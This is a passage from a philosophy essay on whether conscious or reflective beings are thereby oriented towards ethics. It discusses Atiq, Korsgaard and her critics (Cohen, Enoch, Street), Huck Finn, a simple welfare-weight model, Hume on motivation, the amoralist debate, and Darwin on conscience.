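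Atiq's argument also applies to the desires of sadists, which raises a further problem for him. If nothing about how a desire feels shows whose it is, Ann would come to share a sadist's wish to hurt Ben by becoming acquainted with it. Atiq replies that utilitarians also give some weight to the desires of wicked people, and that the needs of others easily outweigh them. He adds that cruel desires probably depend on ignorance of the victim's suffering, so Ann may have good intellectual reasons not to empathise with such a distorted point of view. Even on his first reply, knowing more about other minds would give Ann some cruel motives along with the kind ones. The second reply is harder to reconcile with the rest of his theory, because the sadist's desire is as real as Ben's pain, and someone who declines to become acquainted with it has less complete knowledge of what exists.

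### Knowledge that nobody has

If Atiq is right, an indifferent person is missing part of reality, and we would have ethical concern if our knowledge were more complete. This gives little support to the idea that conscious beings in general are oriented towards ethics. A bee, a newborn or an adult that suffers is acquainted only with its own suffering. A richer or more reflective consciousness wouldn't change that. Ann could learn to notice every shade of her own headaches and be no better acquainted with Ben's. Only something like the "omnisubjective" being that Linda Zagzebski describes, which occupies every subject's point of view at once, would reach the threshold at which concern becomes unavoidable.

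Marshall sets a lower threshold because he thinks we really can be in touch with other creatures' pain. He even thinks we can feel a "long-range" compassion for many creatures at once, by zooming out as we might to take in a landscape. But it is hard to imagine a person whose feelings resembled those of thousands of others at once. Marshall accepts that in complicated situations nobody could be in touch with everyone an action affects, so he needs a different argument for being moral in those situations.

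Atiq's conclusion also covers only the duty to relieve suffering. We can wrong people in ways they never feel, such as by telling them a lie they never discover, and acquaintance with everything they felt wouldn't necessarily give us a motive to be honest. He doesn't expect his argument to change callous people, either. Rupert could accept every step, agree that there is something about the wombat he doesn't know, and go on watching. Atiq hopes only to take away Rupert's belief that he sees the world more objectively than Rahman does.

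To move from that admission to concern, Rupert would have to treat a pain he can't feel as mattering the way his own does. Śāntideva asked his readers to do this. In the translation given in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.93*, he writes that "although I do not feel the suffering of others, it is nevertheless suffering". His readers didn't need direct access to another's pain, but they had to be able to step back from their own suffering, as Nagel did from his headache.

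## Whether ethics begins with reflective self-awareness

A dog that burns its paw pulls away without wondering whether pain is a good enough reason to do so. A woman in a dentist's chair feels a strong impulse to push the drill away, considers it, and decides to sit still. Immanuel Kant thought that morality begins with this ability to step back from an impulse, and Christine Korsgaard has long defended a version of his view. On this view, a creature that can ask whether to act on what it feels has already committed itself to moral reasons, whether or not it realises this, but feeling pleasure and pain alone doesn't give a creature any ethics.

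This view sets a threshold at self-consciousness. Its conclusion is about what a reflective person is committed to, whereas Atiq claims that anyone fully acquainted with another's suffering would have some motive to relieve it. If Kant and Korsgaard are right, someone who ignores other people contradicts something she can't help accepting, but she may keep ignoring them.

### Kant's argument from freedom

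Kant called the principle behind an action its maxim, which includes both what a person proposes to do and why. Korsgaard illustrates this with an example from Plato, in which a friend has left a weapon with me. If I refuse to return it because I want it, my maxim is bad, but if I refuse because he has gone mad and may hurt someone, my maxim is good, although the act is the same. Whether a maxim is good depends on how the act and the reason fit together, since I may keep my own weapon because I want it. Kant's test, the categorical imperative, is to act only on maxims that one could will everyone to follow.

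Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, sets out Kant's first argument that this test applies to every rational being:

1. A rational will has to think of itself as free, because it cannot regard anything outside itself as settling what it will do.
2. The will is a kind of cause, so it needs some law or principle by which it decides.
3. Since nothing outside the will can impose this law, the will must be its own law.
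4. A will under no other law answers only to principles that are laws because of their form, meaning that they hold for all rational beings.
5. The categorical imperative tells us to follow just such principles, so it is the law of a free will.

Kant counts even a person's own desires as outside the will. If the woman in the dentist's chair told herself that she would follow her impulse, whatever it was, she would no longer be deliberating. The fourth step excludes laws such as "obey God", which would apply only to people who had some further reason to obey.

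Kant still wondered how pure reason could motivate creatures like us, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he reversed his argument. He now called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" that needs no proof, and inferred from it that we are free. In his example, a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but he knows that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Some commentators see this as a retreat into dogmatism. Korsgaard thinks the second argument is nearer the truth, but that Kant worried about motivation more than he needed to. In her view, the categorical imperative is part of what it is to act at all, as is the principle of taking the means to one's ends.

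Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't quite establish the moral law. Korsgaard points out in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a law has to cover some range of cases, and the argument leaves that range open. A person might make it her law to follow whatever desire she has at the moment. Or, as an egoist, she might make it her law to serve her own interests over her whole life. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law.

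### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard tries to close this gap by starting from how reflection affects us. She writes that a nonhuman animal's "perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will". People can turn their attention to a desire, and then it no longer moves them automatically. They need a reason to act on it, which for Korsgaard means a consideration that survives this kind of scrutiny. But she thinks our knowledge of our own minds is no more certain than our knowledge of anything else.

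To decide whether a desire is a reason to act, a person needs a standard. Korsgaard thinks people find this standard in their "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A person usually has several such identities, such as mother, Catholic and psychiatrist. At dinner, a psychiatrist may want to tell a good story about a patient, but then reflect that psychiatrists don't do that. Korsgaard thinks obligations come from what our identities forbid, which is why people say they couldn't live with themselves if they did certain things.

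Most of these identities are optional, since people leave professions and lose their faith, so we can ask why any of them should matter. Korsgaard answers that we need some practical identity because we are reflective animals, who cannot act without reasons. This need comes from being human, not from being a psychiatrist or a Catholic. Anyone who takes her particular identities seriously is therefore relying on the importance of her own humanity, and she must value her humanity to have any reasons at all.

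A critic can object that the source of a value need not be valuable. Water is worth having because I am thirsty, but I don't have to value my thirst. Korsgaard can reply that I would be glad to lose my thirst, whereas I can't stop being the one who decides what is worth having. That may show that I must take myself seriously, but it doesn't yet show that I must take anyone else seriously, and Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't show this. I can grant that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, and we may still be in conflict forever.

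Korsgaard's last step draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can be no language that only one person could understand. If I alone could know what a word meant, nothing would count as my using it wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are public in the same way. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will now be ignoring me. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. You would make that demand simply as a person, so you have to accept the same demand from him. She thinks you could avoid this only by hearing his words as mere noise, which is impossible in a language you know.

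This step relies too heavily on the similarity between understanding words and accepting reasons. If you tell me to picture a yellow spot, I can hardly help doing it. But if a man on a bus tells me to give up my seat because he prefers the window, I can understand him and still ask whether his preference gives me any reason to move. Korsgaard adds that, strictly speaking, we automatically consider other people's demands as possible reasons, as we do our own desires. That is more plausible, but an egoist could consider every plea he hears and reject each one.

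### Duties to animals that have none

Korsgaard thinks animals have no obligations, since they can't ask whether their desires are reasons, but that they still matter morally. In *The Sources of Normativity* she describes pain as "the perception of a reason". A hungry animal has a reason to eat, which is that it will otherwise die. It perceives this reason in its hunger without knowing that it has one. She thinks its cries mean that there is a reason to change its condition, and that we can't hear them as mere noise, just as we can't hear a person's words that way.

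Her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) develops the case further. Kant held that only rational beings are ends in themselves, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes us worse towards people. Korsgaard replies that "end in itself" can mean either a being that makes laws for itself and others, which only rational beings can do, or a being whose good everyone has reason to care about. She argues that when we look for food or comfort, we treat our own good as worth pursuing, and most of that good is ours because we are animals, not because we are rational. We therefore already treat the good of a sentient creature as something that matters, and we have no grounds for stopping at our own species, so other animals have claims on us even though they owe us nothing.

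Godfrey-Smith objects that Korsgaard's argument depends on an ambiguity. Korsgaard thinks that in pursuing our ends we take them to be "absolutely good", meaning that everyone can recognise them as good. Everyone might recognise that my dinner is good for anyone in a situation just like mine, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to help me get it, or to help the dog get his. An egoist could give much the same answer to Nagel about his headache, and Korsgaard again needs to show that reasons are public to rule that answer out.

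Godfrey-Smith also doubts that having a good of one's own depends on sentience. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made sweeter nectar within three minutes. Korsgaard allows that if plants differ from animals only in degree, they might be agents in a very elementary sense and have a good that matters. That would be awkward for a theory meant to cover sentient animals, but it wouldn't affect her view of who has duties, because plants can't reflect on what they do.

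### Cohen's Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard's lectures, doubted that we can bind ourselves by laws we make up. If I can repeal my own law whenever I like, it hardly constrains me. *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020) examines Korsgaard's answer that I can't change my law without changing my mind, and can't change my mind without a reason. If I dropped my principles whenever a new impulse came along, I would have no will, and impulses would simply occur in me.

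Cohen's best-known example is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Suppose he has orders to kill a man but feels an urge to let him go. He steps back from the urge, asks whether it gives him a reason to spare the man, decides that a man of honour would not show such weakness, and shoots. Like the psychiatrist, he has reflected and consulted his practical identity, and this led him to commit murder even though his first impulse was merciful.

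Korsgaard holds that the Mafioso's obligation to kill is in a sense real, because on her theory "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She therefore rejects the "easy way out" of saying that he only feels obliged. But she thinks his mistake was to stop reflecting too soon, because if he asked why it matters to be strong and honour-bound, he would find that it depends on the value of his own humanity. That would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and he would have to give up being a Mafioso.

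Velleman thinks this reply concedes more than it appears to. For Kant, each murder would require the Mafioso to will a principle of killing that he couldn't consistently will for everyone, so each murder would be irrational. Korsgaard's Mafioso, however, adopted his principles long ago. As he pulls the trigger, he has real reasons to kill. His opposing reasons are reasons to become a different kind of man, which he can't do on the spot. Velleman finds this plausible. On his reading, the killing is still wrong, but the man is irrational because of who he has become, not because he acts on the reasons he now has.

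*Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard against both critics, arguing that they overlook how inadequate reflection accounts for immoral actions. This is reasonable as long as "inadequate" doesn't simply mean "leading to the wrong answer", which would make the defence circular. Korsgaard can avoid the circularity because she can say which question the Mafioso failed to ask. But the defence then depends entirely on where asking it would lead him, and the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's most needs support. O'Shea's *A Law of One's Own* argues that Korsgaard can't justify the standards people are supposed to use to criticise their identities, and that the laws they give themselves are therefore arbitrary.

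Nothing forces the Mafioso to ask the question, either. Korsgaard says that reflection has authority over us but that we can resist it. She thinks the rest of us should try to bring him to the point where he can't see how to go on living like this. That is sensible advice, but he wouldn't need our help if self-awareness were enough to make him care about his victims.

### Declining to be an agent

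Philosophers call Korsgaard's approach constitutivism because it derives norms from what constitutes action, meaning what makes something an action. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, rather than merely playing it badly. Similarly, if governing oneself by universal principles is part of acting, nobody can act while rejecting those principles altogether.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who accepts all this and isn't bothered. If he can't count as an agent unless he aims to hold himself together as one, he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without that aim. He asks why he should be an agent instead. If there is a reason, it seems it can't come from the nature of agency, because he is asking whether to be an agent in the first place. If there is no reason, the rules of agency look as optional as the rules of chess.

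Korsgaard replies that we can't opt out, because choosing not to act is itself an action. But we can be stuck with something that has no authority over us. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may still wonder why he should try to win.

A better reply is that constitutivists don't need to give the shmagent a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man who had no good reason to become a father can still have reasons to feed his children. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that the objection is overrated, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

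Enoch's objection is probably weaker against Korsgaard's starting point than Cohen's is against her conclusion. Enoch's shmagent asks why he should be an agent, so he is already stepping back and looking for a reason. Cohen's Mafioso, however, is an agent by any ordinary standard and has no need to opt out of agency. Atiq complains that Kantian assumptions about agency have no use outside ethics. That seems unfair to Korsgaard's starting point, since she gives the same account of belief, in which we step back from what we seem to see and ask whether to believe it.

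### Street's Caligula

A defender of Korsgaard can say that the Mafioso hasn't thought hard enough, but Sharon Street discusses an ideally coherent Caligula who has. This character, whom she takes from Allan Gibbard, values torturing people above everything else, knows all the relevant facts, and has no conflicting values. Street agrees with Korsgaard that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, but she denies that valuing something commits anyone to valuing humanity. She concludes that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people, and that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him.

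If Korsgaard's argument works, a coherent Caligula is impossible. By her reasoning, since he values torture, he must value his own humanity as the source of his reasons, and therefore everyone else's. Street would be assuming that this argument fails if she simply described him as coherent, so the example can't refute Korsgaard by itself.

Street also argues against the step to humanity. Suppose Caligula asks why he should take any of his values seriously. If he keeps some of them in place while he asks, he can answer by appealing to those, and he will find an answer he likes in his love of torture. If he sets them all aside, he has no standard left by which anything, including his humanity, could count as a reason. He doesn't have to conclude in either case that humanity is valuable. Korsgaard would say that he needs to value something to act at all. Street can accept this, because Caligula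 does value something.

Korsgaard might appeal instead to the communication between Caligula and his victims. He enjoys their pleas only because he understands them, so he can't be hearing them as noise, and he knows that he is dealing with someone. But he takes a plea to stop as a reason to continue, so understanding a plea evidently doesn't make a person treat it as a reason to help.

Korsgaard could still ask Caligula how he would like it if someone did that to him. Most people would resent it, and resentment includes the thought that the other person has no right to do this. Caligula might only dislike it. He would fight back as he would against a wolf, without thinking his attacker was doing anything wrong, so he would not be making a demand that he had to let others make of him. Korsgaard says her argument never really fails in this way. She may be right about nearly everyone we will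 ever meet, because nearly everyone resents being hurt. But then the argument works partly because people already feel resentment, and a being could apparently reflect without feeling it.

### How much consciousness, and how much morality

Korsgaard's view requires self-consciousness, in the sense of the ability to think about one's own desires and ask whether to act on them. This requires access consciousness, since a desire has to be available for reasoning before anyone can question it. The view doesn't require rich or vivid experience. The composer who hears more in Debussy than the child does is no closer to the moral law for that reason. Chalmers's Vulcans, who reason and have projects but feel no pleasure or pain, would seem to qualify, and so might an artificial person that had aims and could question them, whether or not it felt anything.

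Korsgaard also specifies that she means the structure of the human mind, not the habit of being thoughtful, which only some people have. Nearly every adult therefore meets her threshold, including the Mafioso, so this kind of self-awareness can't explain why one adult is kinder than another.

It is less clear that reflection tells anyone what to do. Kant's test rules some things out. In his example, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will his maxim as a law for all and still expect it to get him the money. But many maxims pass. Velleman describes how a person who wants to overeat looks for something special about the occasion, even if it is only that today is Tuesday. He can will that anyone may overeat on Tuesdays. Velleman thinks this is no objection to Kant's test as a test of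 what is permissible. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to get all their reasons from the test, because a person still has to choose among the many permissible options.

Korsgaard gets more content from practical identities, but she agrees that we owe these partly to our culture and the accidents of birth. When we act, she says, our impulses are simply there for us to accept or reject. So what a reflective creature comes to value depends a good deal on what it already wanted. Darwin expected any social animal with a sufficiently developed intellect to acquire a conscience, but a social animal has some feeling for its companions before it reflects. Unless Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity succeeds, reflection lets a creature question its desires but does not guarantee that it will come to care about others.

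### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn and Jim, who has escaped from slavery, are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft. Huck's conscience troubles him because he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. As he paddles off in a canoe to turn Jim in, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend now. Two armed men looking for runaways stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says he is white, and lets them believe there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong, but he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves in future to do whatever comes handiest.

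Huck certainly reflects. He steps back from his wish to protect Jim, asks whether he ought to act on it, and decides that he ought not to. But he judges by the standards of a slave-owning town, so his conclusion is wrong, and his feelings lead him to do the right thing anyway.

Nomy Arpaly argues that this was no accident. Over their weeks together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although this hasn't yet changed his opinions about slavery. Huck helps Jim because of Jim's humanity, which is also what makes helping him right. As Shepherd and Levy explain, Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise even though he isn't conscious, under any suitable description, of the facts that make his action right. A person can therefore act for a moral reason without recognising it as one.

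A Kantian can reply that Huck was just lucky. Kant thought that people who help others out of sympathy deserve encouragement, but that their actions have no true moral worth. His reason was that sympathy leads to the right action only when circumstances happen to be favourable. Barbara Herman gives the example of a sympathetic man who sees someone struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. The sympathy that leads him to help his neighbours would also lead him to help a thief.

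Arpaly's reading gives her a good answer to Herman's example. Herman's man responds to a stranger's struggle whatever its cause, whereas Huck responds to what makes helping Jim right. But Huck's response doesn't reach far beyond Jim. Later in the book he invents a story about a steamboat accident and says that nobody was hurt, but that it killed a black man. He is playing a part, but he shows no discomfort. If he had understood why he was right to protect Jim, he could have applied the same reason to people he had never met. Reflection could have helped him do this if he had started from what he had seen in Jim rather than from what the town had taught him.

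Huck's case therefore suggests that a person can notice, care and act without judging on reflection that he is right to, though perhaps not with much moral understanding. It doesn't show that a creature incapable of reflection could do the same, because Huck has language and a sense of himself, and both may have helped him see Jim as a person. The four-year-old who gives away her biscuit is a better test of whether such a creature could.

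Korsgaard's account of how people obligate one another fits the scene on the river surprisingly well. Jim calls out to Huck, who finds that he can't go on as before. But Huck never endorses Jim's claim on him, and he rejects it when he reflects on it. If Jim gave him a reason anyway, Huck could respond to a moral reason that had failed the test of his own reflection.

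## The case that ethics is a separate addition

Sharon Street's Caligula reflects on his desires and remains cruel. If he is possible, reflection doesn't supply concern for others, and it is doubtful that feeling pain or seeing people clearly does either. Perhaps concern is simply a further ingredient, which a mind can have or lack whatever else is true of it. The argument for this view begins with how little a being needs in order to be a moral patient:

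1. A being is a moral patient if its life can go well or badly for it, and being sentient is enough for that.
2. A being's life can go well or badly although it has no idea that anyone else's can.
3. A being that does know how others are faring can still give this no weight when it decides what to do.
4. Ethical orientation requires both some representation of others' welfare and some weight on it.
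5. So a being can be a moral patient without any ethical orientation.

The argument again starts from sentientism. In *Sentience and Morality*, McGinn points out that much of conscious life has no moral importance, since nobody has a duty to make people see more yellow. The states that create obligations for others are ones like pain, boredom and thwarted desire. A calf's hunger is enough to explain why the hungry calf matters morally.

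The examples of newborns and bees support the second step, which is enough to refute the idea that every conscious being has some ethical orientation. On the threshold reading, any mind that is clear and reflective enough has an ethical orientation. To refute that reading, the argument needs the third step to hold even for the clearest possible minds, and McDowell and Atiq each deny something close to that.

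### Two creatures and a hungry neighbour

Suppose two creatures get the same pleasure from the same food and the same pain from the same hunger. Each chooses the option with the higher value V, where

V = a × own welfare + b × other's welfare.

The weight a measures how much a creature's own welfare counts in its choices, and b measures how much another's does. Both creatures have a = 1, but the first has b = 0 and the second has b = 0.5. Each finds a bush of ripe fruit with a hungry animal lying beside it, too weak to pick any. If the creature eats all the fruit, its welfare is 10 and the hungry animal's stays at −8. If the creature leaves half the fruit where the animal can reach it, its own welfare is 7 and the animal's rises to 0.

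| Option | Own welfare | Other's welfare | V if b = 0 | V if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat everything | 10 | −8 | 10 | 6 |
| Leave half | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The first creature eats everything and the second leaves half. Sharing makes a creature worse off by 3 and the other animal better off by 8, so a creature that gives its own interests a weight of a = 1 will share if b, the weight it gives the other animal's interests, is greater than 3/8. A creature with b = 0.3 cares a little about the other animal but still eats everything.

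Both creatures are moral patients to the same degree, and starving either would wrong it equally. The example proves that a full description of a creature's pleasures and pains in eating and going hungry doesn't determine b, but it doesn't prove that such creatures could exist. The formula lets b take any value, and someone who thinks that fully grasping another's hunger already involves caring about it will object to this.

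We also can't infer much about b from a single choice. If the third animal were strong enough to put up a fight that reduced the eater's payoff by 4, eating everything would be worth only 6, and the indifferent creature would also leave half. Indifference is also different from malice. Suppose a creature that has eaten its fill could trample the leftovers, losing 1 in the process but keeping its neighbour at −8. It would do this if b = −0.5, because its neighbour's hunger would then be worth 4 to it, but not if b = 0.

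In real animals, caring about others usually hurts, so we might doubt that the two creatures could feel alike. A third creature could have b = 0 but feel half of any suffering it sees. Eating everything in front of its hungry neighbour would lower its welfare from 10 to 6, so it leaves half, as the creature with b = 0.5 does. But if it can eat on the far side of the bush, where it doesn't see the neighbour, it eats everything and gets the full 10. The creature with b = 0.5 leaves half even when it could eat out of sight, because it is concerned about the other animal. The third creature wants to stop feeling bad, like someone who would take Atiq's anti-empathy pill.

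Someone who thinks real concern has to be felt can suppose that the creature with b = 0.5 feels some distress at its neighbour's hunger. Its experience would then differ from the indifferent creature's, but only because it cares, so the distress would be part of what we added.

### Hume on what reason can do

The best-known support for the third step is David Hume's argument, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. One concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to pay what he owes. The other concerns causes and effects. We can use it to learn what will bring us pleasure or pain, but learning that a cause and an effect are connected wouldn't move us if we cared about neither. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions", meaning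 that it only directs impulses that come from somewhere else. It can't restrain an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

On Hume's account, we can criticise a passion as unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when I want a fruit that I wrongly think is delicious, or if it leads me to choose means that won't work. So he says that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched isn't going against reason.

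In his next sentence, which gets less attention, he writes that it is no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin in order to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. So neither b = 0 nor an enormous b is contrary to reason. He also thinks it can be reasonable to prefer a lesser good of one's own to a greater one, so reason doesn't fix a either. This gives egoists little support, because if concern for others is something added to reason, so is concern for oneself.

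Hume also explains why reason often seems to move us. Some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason. On Hume's view, Korsgaard's woman in the dentist's chair sits still because a calm desire for healthy teeth outweighs a violent desire to escape.

One of Hume's arguments is weak because it assumes that a passion represents nothing. He says that when he is angry he refers to nothing else, any more than when he is thirsty or over five feet tall. But we are angry with somebody about something, and the creature that leaves half the fruit is concerned about a particular animal.

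Modern Humeans rely instead on a difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so contrary evidence counts against it. A desire is for the world to be a certain way, so the fact that the animal is still hungry is no reason to stop wanting it fed. If no single mental state could have both directions of fit, a belief that the animal is hungry could never itself be a desire to feed it.

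Margaret Little replies that one state could be both a belief and a desire if the belief and the desire had different contents. A virtuous person's state of mind might be both a belief that the animal ought to be fed and a desire that someone feed it. Russ Shafer-Landau gives the example of a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, goes to law school, and drops out after discovering a love of carpentry. He thinks her belief led her to enroll without any desire to be a lawyer. A Humean can suggest that she wanted to please her parents or make money.

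This debate remains open, but the third step doesn't depend on Hume being right. Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but that exhaustion or depression can stop them, so on his view too a person can have moral knowledge without being moved by it. Hume's theory also wouldn't establish the third step by itself, because even if concern always requires a desire, that desire might accompany every clear belief about suffering. To exclude this, Humeans add that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so that either could occur without the other. That claim is very nearly the third step itself, so an opponent is unlikely to grant it.

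Hume did not advocate indifference. He traced concern for others to benevolence and to sympathy, which he describes as "the conversion of an idea into an impression". When I see you wince, I form an idea of your pain, and my imagination makes the idea so lively that it becomes a feeling of my own. But sympathy spreads opinions as well as feelings, which is perhaps how Huckleberry Finn absorbed his town's views about slavery. Because sympathy depends on imagination, it also weakens with distance. Hume remarks that a mirror breaking at home troubles us more than a house burning down hundreds of miles away. In human beings, then, b varies with who is suffering and how near they are.

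### The amoralist

Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motivation to avoid it. Other motives may be stronger, and most internalists allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat the motivation altogether. If they are right, at least one kind of knowledge brings concern with it, because anyone who judged that she ought to feed a hungry animal would have some motivation to feed it.

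In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2023) considers internalism alongside two other attractive claims: that moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, and Hume's view that every motive involves a desire distinct from any belief. Together, the three claims seem to imply that a belief can guarantee a desire with which it has no necessary connection. A. J. Ayer escaped the conflict by denying that moral judgements are beliefs, McDowell by rejecting Hume's view, and Philippa Foot by rejecting internalism. Smith wants to keep all three. He thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that we would all want it done if we were fully rational. In his view, it is irrational to believe this and not want the act done, so the belief will move a person as long as she is rational.

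Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motives reliably change when their moral judgements do. Suppose Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic, becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. We expect her to stop protesting. An externalist, who denies any necessary link between judgement and motive, has to explain this change by a further desire. Smith thinks this could only be a desire to do whatever is right. He calls having only that desire "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about the welfare of those they love.

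Externalists reply that a good person can both want to do what is right and care directly about other people. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that someone who starts helping because it is right may come to want to help for its own sake. The two desires can also conflict. Huck Finn sets off in the canoe to betray Jim because he wants to do right, but he doesn't go through with it because he cares about Jim.

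David Brink objects to internalism by appealing to the amoralist, who recognises moral demands as genuine but doesn't care about them. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), which sides with Brink, describes an amoralist who agrees that one act would be right but chooses another because it suits her better. We might be shocked at her character, but what she says makes sense. Brink can still explain why most people aren't like her. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume believed, nearly everyone will have some desire to act morally, although nothing in the idea of morality guarantees it.

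Internalists usually reply, following R. M. Hare, that the amoralist makes moral judgments only in inverted commas, so that when she calls an act "wrong", she means that other people call it wrong. An unrepentant criminal uses the word this way when he tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. Brink objects that this reply fails to take the amoralist seriously, since she may mean exactly what the rest of us mean.

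Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, thinks that complaint begs the question, and asks us to imagine a whole planet of amoralists. Scientists in its university morality departments discover and record the moral facts, but their findings don't affect anyone's desires or actions. Lenman finds this preposterous, because if the people there have never cared about goodness, it is hard to see what makes goodness the thing they are studying. He compares them to aliens who never eat but investigate a property that turns out to belong to all and only delicious food. Our chefs would find the results useful, but the aliens would not have been making judgements about taste.

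This is a strong argument against a planet of amoralists. It is less convincing against a single amoralist on a planet like ours, who could have learned her moral words from people who care. Suppose a woman spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. Eventually she feels she has done enough and loses all motivation to help, but still thinks she ought to. It would be odd to say that "ought" has changed its meaning for her. Some internalists now require only that related judgements motivate someone, such as her own earlier judgements or those of her community. That seems reasonable, but it allows for the possibility of a single amoralist.

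Neither side's victory would do much harm to the argument for a separate addition. If Brink is right, a being can understand morality completely and not care. If Hare is right, the amoralist doesn't make real moral judgements at all, so she lacks moral understanding as well as concern. The inhabitants of Lenman's planet might feel pain as sharply as we do, and keep excellent records of one another's pain, whichever account of their vocabulary is correct. (Philosophers often cite psychopaths as real amoralists.)

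### A bee with a conscience

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and help them. Intellect lets it remember what it did and compare its motives.

Darwin traces regret to a comparison between a past impulse and the social instincts. Hunger and the desire for revenge are strong for a time but hard even to recall once satisfied, whereas the social instincts are always present. A man who has stolen food remembers the theft when he is no longer hungry and still cares about other people and their opinion of him. He feels that he followed the wrong impulse and resolves to act differently. Darwin observes that swallows often desert their nestlings late in the autumn,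 when the urge to migrate overcomes them. He thinks the mother would feel an agony of remorse if she had a human memory and kept picturing her young dying of cold and hunger. Language also lets a community tell its members how to behave, and habit makes them readier to obey.

In this account, intellect works on concerns that the animal already has. An equally intelligent animal with no social instincts might regret a missed meal or a foolish risk, but it would regret nothing for another's sake. Darwin describes a man without sympathy whose selfish desires still seem strong when he looks back on them. He restrains himself only because he fears punishment and believes that considering others will serve his own interests in the long run. He behaves like the creature with b = 0 when its neighbour can fight back.

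The kind of conscience an animal acquires also depends on its instincts. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. A bee with this kind of conscience would feel guilty about sparing her brother, much as Huck feels guilty about protecting Jim. She would care strongly about the hive but little or not at all about her brother's welfare.

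The example drew criticism. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the foundations of social order. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that its general acceptance would mean the end of human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue had so weak a basis.

Henry Sidgwick made a better objection, that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution. If he was right, intellect improves existing instincts as well as working on them. Darwin answered that human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. His answer is good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee mildness, but it doesn't show what people or bees would decide if they thought about the matter for longer.

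Yet Darwin's theory also makes morality likely wherever animals live together. He argued that communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and raise the most young, so natural selection would increase sympathy. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that even without competition between communities, selection can favour helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related (normally 0.5 for full siblings), exceeds the cost. Hamilton's rule concerns the spread of genes, not what an animal wants, but it gives a reason to expect b above zero in animals that raise their young or live among kin. A clever, sentient mind with b close to zero would be most likely in a species with solitary ancestors and no parental care.

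Darwin also considered a theory he found in Adam Smith and Alexander Bain, that seeing someone cold or hungry revives our own painful memories and we help in order to get rid of those memories. On this theory, we would all resemble the creature that eats on the far side of the bush. He objected that anyone's suffering would stir such memories, whereas we sympathise far more with those we love. The objection isn't decisive, because love might only make our distress more intense, but it suggests that we care who is suffering as well as how bad it makes us feel.

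### Whether indifference is a mistake

The creature with b = 0 and the creature with b = 0.5 both correctly put their neighbour's hunger at −8, and neither feels it. Philosophers who think that indifference is ignorance will still say that the creature with b = 0 doesn't fully know the hunger. If they insist that a creature that truly grasped the −8 would respond to it, they face the same circularity as Murdoch's defenders did over Julius King.

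Someone who thinks ethics is a separate addition can still condemn indifference to suffering. McGinn imagines aliens who think their highest duty is to keep objects polished and straight, and who regard suffering as morally insignificant. If we told them that pain matters because it is a conscious state, they could ask why being conscious makes such a difference, and he isn't sure what we could add. If Lee is right that pain is bad because of how it feels, these aliens are wrong. A defender of the separate addition can agree with Lee and deny only that the aliens' moral mistake must result from an earlier, non-moral one.

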